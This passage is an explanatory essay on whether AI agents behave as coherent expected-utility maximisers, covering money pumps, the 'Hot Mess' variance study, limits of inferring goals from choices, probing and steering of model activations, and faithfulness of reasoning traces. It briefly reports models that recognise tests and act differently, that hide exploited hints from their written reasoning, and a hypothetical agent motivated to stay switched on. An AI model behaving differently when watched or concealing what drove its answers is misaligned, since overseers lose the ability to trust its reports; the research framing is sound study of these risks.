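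A less obvious problem arises if AI systems design their own successors. Imagine a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without the cycle has to drop one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then give up resources to get A rather than C, which its designer would see as making things worse. A system with inconsistent preferences may therefore have reason not to correct them in its successor.

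Bales also points to organisations that have survived fierce competition without becoming consistent. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and three directors whose individual preferences are consistent can still produce majorities for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Democracies can do the same when governments change. Either nobody exploits these cycles much, or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. The comparison is loose, because a board can notice a cycle and stop, but it shows that competition need not remove every cycle.

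Developers' efforts should still bring systems closer to expected-utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, especially in common situations or where somebody is likely to exploit a mistake. Yudkowsky conceded that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems, but argued that a powerful machine will look coherent to people if they can't spot its mistakes. That may be enough to predict how such a machine deals with people, but it would not be enough to predict how it deals with other machines, which might detect mistakes that people miss.

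### What the conclusion would predict

Even the full conclusion, that advanced agents will maximise expected utility, would predict very little by itself, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales replies that we have to say which utility functions advanced systems are likely to have. We might infer this from how developers train current systems, or from a general expectation that successful agents have fairly simple goals.

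Predictions about the agent then depend mostly on its goal. Bales's example is a system that gains one unit of utility for each game of chess it wins, with no limit on where, when or how many. Such a system would have reason to acquire resources and stay switched on, because both lead to more wins. Somebody who knew only that it pursued this goal fairly competently would predict much the same thing. A small cycle in its preferences about opening moves would hardly change that prediction.

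### Do larger models make more consistent mistakes?

If the argument from exploitation is right, more capable agents should be more coherent, and researchers can look for this trend in real systems. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) predicted the opposite, that more intelligent agents would be less coherent. On this view, people are the cleverest animals and also a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. Bales mentions similar evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences that can conflict.

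Sohl-Dickstein later joined a group that tested a version of the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from run to run. If the right answer is 10 and a model answers 13 every time, its error is all bias. If it answers 7, 10 and 13 on three runs, its average is right and its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

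The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind the best models of late 2026. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether it wants to survive.

The clearest result is that, in every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

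Model size had mixed effects on the share of error that came from variance. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, both their bias and their variance fell on general-knowledge questions. On easy questions variance fell faster, so its share of the error shrank. On the hardest questions its share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks may have learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

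When o4-mini's answers to the science questions were averaged, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, and bias did not change. A model whose error is half variance would therefore have a variance share of only 20 per cent after averaging four answers. Averaging is much less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged. Asking models to reason for longer, through the settings that developers provide, improved accuracy and slightly lowered variance's share of error for every model except Sonnet 4. This is consistent with the result on length, which concerns attempts that happened to run long, not changes in how much reasoning a model may do.

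### How much the study says about rationality

None of this measures violations of the axioms. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in every run has no variance, but a trader could use those preferences to take money from it every time. The agent that chooses between Austin and Boston by coin toss never suffers a sure loss if it follows Thornley's rule, even though its choices vary from run to run.

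The share of variance also behaves oddly as a model improves. For software repairs, Hägele and colleagues scored each automatic test of the repaired code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and measured the distance from a perfect score. For a single test, this works out as follows:

| Runs that pass | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
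| 27 of 30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The "incoherence" share on a single test equals the pass rate. A model that goes from never passing a test to passing it nine times in ten has become far more reliable, but its "incoherence" on that test has risen from zero to 90 per cent. Once it passes every time, no error remains and the test drops out of the calculation. This might explain part of the pattern with model size, since larger models start to get hard questions right some of the time and stop getting easy ones wrong. The multiple-choice results use a logarithmic version of the measure, so their link to the pass rate is looser. The pass rate does not explain the result on length, because the shorter and longer attempts were about equally accurate.

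A forum user called RobertM made related complaints in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The paper's measure would rate a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias as highly incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong, and would rate a broken model that gives the same answer to everything as perfectly coherent. RobertM also reads the results on model size as leaning against the paper's conclusion. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. RobertM sees no basis for extending trends in small models to superintelligent ones.

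In the replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers conceded part of this criticism. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and they revised their blog post to clarify that they had measured only the make-up of errors. But they stood by the paper's main claims, pointing out that the share of error due to variance rose with measures of intelligence in two of their three settings. They also regard measured trends as a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

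However, those two settings provide weak support. One is the experiment with small networks imitating an optimiser. The other is a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A commenter on the same thread suggested that people may call a thermostat more coherent than Google only because the thermostat has one simple aim.

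*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the result on length may come from the questions. On many questions, only one or two answers have a short, plausible argument behind them, while a long argument can lead to almost any answer. Longer attempts would then vary more whichever model made them. Researchers would have to control the length of reasoning to tell the two explanations apart. The experiment with reasoning settings comes closest to doing this, and more reasoning usually lowered the share of error due to variance slightly.

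Even so, the study is evidence against the view that every failure of advanced AI is the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, since many failures on long tasks in 2025 were not repeatable. The axioms could still be becoming a better description of models overall, as Mazeika and colleagues found for preferences between outcomes, because a model can become more orderly in most of its choices while its remaining errors become more random.

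### Training, selection and markets

Whether future systems come closer to the axioms probably depends more on what developers reward than on exploitation in general. Ordinary training rewards success at tasks, which reduces bias and variance together. One of the Hot Mess researchers remarked that the leading companies put no real pressure on the balance between the two. Training also rewards success only in the situations it includes, so a system may, as Bales notes, resemble an expected-utility maximiser in similar settings but not elsewhere.

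Some training aims directly at consistency. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, describe methods that teach models to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue, and others that give a model a stable character. They expect longer tasks to increase the pressure towards consistency, because an agent that meets repeated setbacks has to decide each time whether to persist, change its approach or ask for help, and agents that work together need to predict one another. But they cite evidence that a model's persona still drifts over long conversations, and that training for consistency can strengthen harmful traits as readily as good ones. A stable persona also doesn't imply a stable utility function, since a person can have a very steady character and still choose A and D in Allais's problem.

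Selection by customers is similarly uneven. If an agent will sell something for less than it would pay to buy it back, like the small model in Tak and colleagues' experiments, its owner will see the loss in the accounts within days and either replace the agent or add a rule that stops the trade. But nobody will notice, or pay to fix, a cycle in its preferences among three charities it never has to choose between.

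Software agents may face more of this pressure than people or company boards do. Bales raises the possibility that an adversary could obtain an AI system's code, which would make some kinds of exploitation easier. Anyone can already download an open-weight model, try millions of trades on a private copy, and use the successful ones against every other copy in use. An exploiter would gain far more from finding a cycle in the preferences of a model that shops for a million households than from finding one in a single person's. Markets will probably push hardest towards consistency where agents trade with strangers at stated prices, which is also where models already score best. They give developers much less reason to fix inconsistencies on subjects such as religion and personal freedom, where Ajayi and colleagues found models least consistent.

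## Why can choices alone not prove that an agent is rational?

An agent's choices alone cannot prove that it is rational, in the sense that it has goals and chooses well in light of them. This would be true even if training and market pressure produced an agent that passed every consistency test anyone gave it. Part of the problem is that testers see only a sample of what an agent does, but much of it would remain even for an observer who knew how the agent would act in every possible situation.

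### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, imagines such an observer, who knows which action *a* the agent would take after any history *h* of the world up to that point. The observer can then define a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent gains 1 at every step, and any agent that behaved differently would gain less. The agent therefore maximises this utility function whatever it does. That is true even of a robot that constantly twitches, or a program that always chooses an action starting with the letter A, although neither seems to want anything. A money pump would not show that they are irrational either. If the robot paid to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, this utility function would reward exactly those swaps.

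People also sometimes pay to end up where they started. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped its passenger. The passenger is not worried, because they wanted the trip.

Shah's construction works because no history occurs twice. If an agent takes A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday, we can treat A on Monday and A on Wednesday as different outcomes, so its preferences don't form a cycle.

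Philosophers have argued about a similar move since 1991, when John Broome invented a man called Maurice. As Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes the case, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His explanation is that staying at home looks cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering, but not if the alternative is Rome. If these are two different outcomes, his preferences contain no cycle:

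home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

Maurice's explanation is reasonable, but Broome objected that if we always allow such redescriptions, transitivity rules out nothing. One of his remedies was to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A tester who follows this rule has to judge which preferences are reasonable, but expected utility theory leaves that to the agent. Another philosopher, Dreier, suggested asking Maurice whether he would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, a choice nobody could offer him. Mamou objects that someone with the same cycle and an equally good reason could fail this test. That person might choose home over Rome only because they would be homesick in Rome, knowing that they could have stayed home.

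In practice, testers decide in advance which differences can matter. A GARP test assumes that the agent cares about the quantities of apples and loaves, but not about the day or the other baskets on offer. Under that assumption, some purchases conflict. But an agent can fail the test because it cares about something the tester left out, as Maurice cares about looking brave.

A theorist can also give the idea content by using it to make predictions. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number can encode any behaviour if the theorist may interpret it freely, since its digits could list the agent's answers. They therefore restricted how a belief could affect decisions in their study. For the most capable language models, one degree of belief still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in decisions when both the subject and the way of posing the decision were new. We cannot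 use Shah's utility function for the twitching robot to make predictions, because we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function down.

The objection also weakens forecasts less than it weakens proofs. Shah agrees that nobody would build an intelligent machine that only twitches, but regards this as a fact about people that does not follow from the axioms. Grace argues that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

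### The same choices can serve opposite goals

Even when a tester has settled which outcomes matter, an agent's choices alone do not show which of those outcomes it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a *reward function*, which scores what happens, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's good reasoning and all of its biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

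Suppose a customer in a café always orders tea when coffee is also available. Here are three explanations:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Orders tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Watching the customer in more cafés would not help, because the observer can extend each explanation to cover whatever the customer does next. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since a planner that ignores rewards could have produced that behaviour.

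Even a perfect score on a consistency test does not prove that an agent is rational. If an agent's purchases maximise a utility function U, they also minimise −U, so they could come from an agent that always gets what it most wants or from one that always gets what it least wants. An economist who defines preference as a pattern in choices can treat these as the same agent, which works for predicting purchases but not for helping the agent. For example, if a customer loves coffee but keeps ordering tea by mistake, a good assistant would bring coffee.

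Armstrong and Mindermann study machines that learn what people want by watching them. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly such a machine could do if it assumed nothing about how people turn what they want into choices. Whatever the machine did, some reward function consistent with the evidence would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

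When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They proved that, on this measure, all three explanations in the table are among the simplest available.

The proof starts from the fact that if a planner and a reward function explain a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function generates that behaviour. The instruction to do this is short, so an explanation cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Adding a few lines to that description, such as "ignore the rewards and do this", turns it into an explanation. Reversing an explanation also adds little length, since it takes only a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward function.

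A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, one that separates what they want from their biases, is probably longer than a description of the behaviour alone. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of their behaviour needs only the prices, but a sensible explanation also has to specify how much the bias adds to each price. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer but do not prove it.

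Suppose the shortest description of someone's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits, the explanation that ignores rewards adds 100 bits, and the sensible one adds 1,000. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit, so the sensible explanation starts out 2⁹⁰⁰ times less likely. More data cannot change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. Someone could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, so the proof covers only reasonable languages, in which a short program can express steps such as adding a minus sign.

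An observer needs further assumptions about how the agent plans or what it is likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", because observation cannot supply them. A common one is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so they choose an option worth 2 over one worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time. This rules out a customer who seeks out what they hate. But it also implies that mistakes are random, so anyone who makes the same mistake every time appears to like the result. Other researchers have allowed for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred the bias and the preferences together.

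People often agree about what somebody else wants, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions, but not all. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to Allais's problem were rational, and that some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of them.

Evidence of how an agent works can sometimes show what it wants when its choices fit more than one explanation. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one very unlikely hand would beat hers. Bob is betting as if he has it, but Alice stays in. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We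 would still have to confirm that a variable called "card estimate" holds an estimate based on the cards.

### Choices nobody has tested

Real testers know far less than a complete policy. Suppose apples and loaves cost 1 token each. An agent buys 5 of each with 10 tokens, then 10 of each with 20 tokens. Next, the price of a loaf doubles and the agent has 36 tokens. Three agents with identical records so far could now make very different purchases:

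| Agent | Apples | Loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Values apples and loaves only in pairs | 12 | 12 |
| Spends half its money on each | 18 | 9 |
| Has inconsistent preferences | 2 | 17 |

The agent that wants pairs maximises the smaller of the two quantities, and the agent that splits its money maximises their product. Both utility functions also fit the earlier purchases. The inconsistent agent violates GARP because it bought 10 of each when 2 apples and 17 loaves would have cost less, and now buys 2 apples and 17 loaves when 10 of each would cost less. The tester could not have predicted this violation from the agent's first two purchases.

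Andrews suggests that once an agent has passed the test, a tester could examine the whole set of credences and utility functions that fit its choices. A longer record of choices shrinks this set, but a finite record always leaves more than one possibility.

A tester can get a statistical guarantee about how an agent will perform in new situations. If the agent passes 300 independent batches of problems drawn at random, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than 1 in 100 further batches drawn in the same way. The guarantee does not cover other kinds of problem, and it offers little protection against an adversary who can search through thousands of batches for one that the agent fails.

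### Which agent took the test?

A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once and play a different role in each, so a tester has to decide whose choices must be consistent. Smolin and Wilder list three possible holders of a belief: the model itself, a single conversation with it, and the model in a particular persona.

Whether a model passes a test of rationality can depend on whether the tester mixes choices it made in different roles. Suppose a model prefers bonds to shares and shares to gold when acting as a pension adviser, but shares to gold and gold to bonds when acting as a trader. Each ranking is consistent, but a tester who combines the adviser's two preferences with the trader's preference for gold over bonds will find a cycle. Andrews's advice to fix one role for each batch of questions prevents this, but a pass then applies only to the model in that role.

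A tester who asks all the questions in one conversation tests only that conversation, not the model. Potash avoided this by starting a new conversation for every question.

Which candidate to test depends on what the test is for. A firm that runs a thousand copies of a model on one trading account loses money if the copies contradict one another, so it should test the model across conversations. Someone who takes all their advice from one conversation mainly needs that conversation to be consistent. Smolin and Wilder propose measuring how closely the candidates agree. Because a model's beliefs can shift as it reasons, they expect it will sometimes be useful to treat a conversation as having beliefs of its own.

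### Behaviour during a test

Testers usually assume an agent behaves the same way outside a test. Budget experiments are easy to recognise, because real shoppers do not divide 100 points between two goods 25 times in a row. Researchers have found that recent language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some behave differently when they do. A model that recognised a consistency test could work out answers that satisfy the axioms, then choose differently when shopping for a user. Testers can hide the questions in ordinary work, but they cannot be certain the model has not noticed.

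Behaviour can also change for more innocent reasons. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, even when they prompted it as an adviser. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged only about £37. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the views of the people it advised. They did not study whether it recognised an experiment, but anyone who had only asked it directly would have badly mispredicted its advice.

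### Impressions of rationality

The participants also rated how logical, reasonable and objective they expected their adviser's judgement to be. On a seven-point scale, the model averaged 5.82 and the human advisers 4.45, a difference of about one standard deviation. These ratings do not measure consistency, because each participant discussed only one decision and had little opportunity to see whether the adviser would contradict itself on another.

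Participants may have been responding to how the model presented its advice. It wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and justified its recommendations much more often. The recommendations themselves were almost the same, averaging £36.70 from the model and £35.90 from the human advisers when they suggested an amount. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference in how much participants finally gave, whether they had talked to the model, a person or nobody.

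Ratings also depend on who the human advisers are. In this experiment, the advisers were other participants chosen at random. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions, including overall quality and how much they would rely on it.

### What a failed test proves

Failing a test of rationality supports a firmer conclusion than passing it. If an agent's purchases violate GARP, no utility function U that always favours a little more can explain them, however many other sensible choices the agent makes. Supposing that the agent seeks what it hates does not help, because minimising −U is the same as maximising U. The tester needs to repeat the questions, since a single contradiction may be a slip.

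What the failure refutes is the standard that the tester stated in advance, and this may be stricter than rationality requires. People who make the typical choices in Ellsberg's problem violate expected utility theory. But they may be following a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler analysed in 1989, which is to judge each option by its expected utility under the least favourable probabilities they consider possible. With 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in the urn, the lowest possible chances of winning are:

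| Bet | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 |

The rule favours red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as many people do. Andrews lists it among the weaker standards a test could use instead. An agent that follows the rule will fail a test of expected utility, and the tester can correctly report that no single set of credences explains its bets. To call the agent irrational, the tester would also have to show that a rational agent must have a single set of credences.

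## What can be learned from an agent's internals and its written reasoning?

Agents that make the same choices may work in different ways, so an outsider can try to examine how they work. Some programs store their probabilities and utilities as labelled numbers, so inspecting them seems easy. A language model instead has billions of unlabelled numbers, but it can write out its reasoning and answer questions about itself. All of this evidence is useful, but it is easy to infer too much from it.

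### A stored reward may not be the goal

If a program keeps a table of probabilities and a reward function, an inspector can read both and check that the program multiplies and adds them correctly. But the reward function may differ from the designers' goal. Parkes and Wellman's review of *machina economicus* gives the example of a foraging agent that plans only a few steps ahead, which can find more food if its designers reward it for something other than food.

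Suppose a robot searches a long corridor for food worth 10 points and can plan three steps ahead. If the food is eight steps away, every plan it considers earns nothing, so it has no reason to prefer either direction and may shuffle back and forth. If the designers add 0.1 points for entering any square it has not visited recently, the robot keeps moving to new squares until the food is within three steps, then goes for the 10 points. It gets more food than before, although nobody wanted it to explore for its own sake.

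An inspector who read this reward function would know what the robot's planner maximises and could predict the robot's next move. But the inspector might wrongly conclude that the designers valued exploration. The exploration bonus makes sense only as a remedy for short-sighted planning, and the reward function doesn't show that. Anyone who later gave the robot a better planner would have to reconsider the reward too.

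### Reading utilities from a neural network

Neural networks do not come with a labelled reward function. Each layer of a language model represents each piece of the text it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that estimates something from these numbers.

To build a probe for utility, researchers first ask the model to choose between many pairs of options and fit a utility to each option. They then show the model each option and record the activations at one layer. Next, a computer finds a weight for each activation, and a constant, that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the fitted utilities:

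estimated utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

If there are only two activations, their weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is zero, then an option that produces activations of 0.5 and 0.2 gets an estimated utility of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The weights also define a *direction*: changing the activations in proportion to the weights raises the estimate fastest. Finally, the researchers test the formula on options they did not use to find the weights.

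Mazeika and colleagues trained probes like this on the outcomes whose utilities they had fitted. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, and probes at deeper layers were generally more accurate. The researchers concluded that the models represent utilities internally.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures something much closer to the output. Before a model produces a word, it gives every candidate a score called a *logit*. The study recorded the logits for the answers "A" and "B" in seven models whose weights are public. If one logit exceeds the other by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. The study then tried to explain these gaps with a simple utility function for portfolios:

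V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the model's aversion to risk. After correction for the models' bias towards one label, this function explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the gaps.

That is a very good fit, but a logit gap is the choice probability on a different scale. Reading it saves the researcher from asking the same question thousands of times. It measures the model's behaviour precisely but reveals little about what produced it.

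Both studies changed the preferences of the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it further. Neither altered an internal signal to see whether the choice changed. Mazeika and colleagues trained the model to answer like a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. In the portfolio study, the researchers trained it towards risk aversions of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new choices. Developers can evidently train a preference into a model with some precision. But this kind of training can change many parts of a network at once, so it does not identify the signal that carries the preference.

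### Changing the signal

A probe can pick up information that the model has but does not use in choosing, and changing that information would not change the model's choices. For example, if a model prefers maths problems to requests for insults, a probe could predict many of its choices just by detecting the topic.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) fed a model its own earlier reasoning about security flaws in software and trained probes to detect whether the reasoning included certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may just have detected what the model was reading.

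Researchers can test whether an internal signal affects a model's choice by changing the signal, keeping the prompt the same, and seeing whether the choice changes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* for preferences between tasks, such as solving an equation or writing a story. They fitted utilities to two models' choices, trained probes on 4,000 tasks to predict those utilities from the models' activations, and tested the probes on other tasks. They then shifted the activations for one task's words along the probe's direction and those for the other task's words in the opposite direction.

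| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between probe and utilities, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation between probe and utilities, new topics | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Effect of pushing along the direction | Chance of choosing a task moved from about 1% to 99% | No comparable effect |

The pushes to Gemma's activations were small, at most 6 per cent of their average size, and pushes of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The signal also seems to reflect more than a task's topic. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe began to rate harmful tasks above harmless ones, but a comparison probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text did not reverse its ratings.

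The probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, but pushing along its direction had no comparable effect in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture, which sends text through different parts of the network, may respond differently to this method. The probe may instead have found a by-product of Qwen's preferences. A tester who had only the correlations would have been more confident about Qwen, although the evidence that the probe's direction affects choices was stronger for Gemma.

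Other work confirms that the direction that best detects a concept in a model is often not the one that best changes it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in several models. The best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, pushing along one direction raised the success score from 0.132 to 0.530. Pushing along the direction that best separated the two kinds of case raised it only to 0.156, and made the model refuse requests and repeat itself.

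Even in Gemma, the direction may not represent only utility. Pushing along it also made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, so the direction may partly reflect a general willingness to comply. Gilg and colleagues found several independent directions that predicted preferences, and they do not claim that theirs is the only one. The options were also tasks with no probabilities attached, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether Gemma weights utilities by probability, which would make it an expected-utility maximiser internally.

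Tak and colleagues studied decisions under risk more directly by inducing emotions inside Qwen3-4B. As they injected more fear into its activations, the utility function that best fitted its choices became gradually more risk-averse. The fear signal therefore affects how the model gambles, but it may not be where the model represents its utilities.

### What a capable agent must know

Maximising expected utility also requires information about the likely results of each action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have this information, however its designers built it.

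The theorem concerns a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the world's rules never change. A tester gives the agent a goal that is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then opening a window, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent does not act at random and that, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

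Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The tester can then work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent always achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible success rate. If it can do this for goals of depth 51, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the true value. If it can do this for goals of depth 201, the estimate is within about 0.06.

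In the proof, a tester offers the agent bets on its own future. Suppose a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The tester sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways: turn left first and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pulls, or turn right first and have it open more than *k* times. If *k* is 6, the second way is more likely to succeed, so a good agent turns right. If *k* is 7, the first is more likely to succeed, so it turns left. From this switch, the tester can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, even without ever having seen the lever.

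This avoids the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because the tester sets the goal instead of inferring it. However, the result covers only what the agent knows, not what it would pursue if left alone. The theorem also differs from Savage's in requiring the agent to be competent. A theorist can sometimes attribute credences and utilities to an agent that acts at random, but such an agent could not meet this requirement. The tester recovers probabilities close to the true ones, because an agent with badly wrong probabilities would fail at too many goals.

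The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens one time in a thousand, the error for goals of depth 201 can be as large as 0.0035, more than three times the probability. An agent could therefore meet every requirement and still be badly wrong about how likely a disaster is. There is no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices contain no information about these probabilities.

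The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions. The tester could recover the probabilities from the table, even though the program never calculated with them.

Richens and colleagues tried their method on an agent in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the average error still fell as the agent learned to reach deeper goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they see only in part, and showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough. To apply the theorem to a language model, a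 user would still have to establish first that the model meets the competence requirement, which is hard in a world as large as ours.

### Does the written reasoning give the real reasons?

Many language models write a reasoning trace before they answer. A trace in which the model lists probabilities, multiplies them by payoffs and picks the option with the highest total is good evidence of expected-utility maximisation only if the trace is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what determined the decision.

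Testing this is difficult because nobody normally knows what determined the decision. The hint test solves the problem by planting a cause:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model's answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change.
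4. The researcher checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When they trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting hints, the models learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

More recent models do better on a similar test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Text hints changed an answer 10,276 times. Young judged the reasoning traces in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether each trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched the traces for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

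| Model | Faithful, phrase search and panel | Faithful, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All twelve models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models on one measure and seventh on the other. The measures differ most on the professor hint, where the phrase search and panel counted 97.3 per cent of traces as faithful and Claude counted only 53.9 per cent. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Such a trace acknowledges the hint if a mention is enough, but it isn't faithful if the professor's opinion determined the answer. Claude's measure is closer to what matters here, although Claude may misjudge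 individual traces.

The comparison with 2025 is also unreliable. DeepSeek-R1's figure rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent between the two studies, but this does not show that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, the scoring was different, and the model version may have changed.

Models acknowledged some influences much more often than others. Claude judged the traces faithful 79 per cent of the time when the hint came from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 36 per cent when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before. Size explained very little of the difference between models. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 88 per cent of the traces but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero, so a user who saw only its answers would not have learned about the hints.

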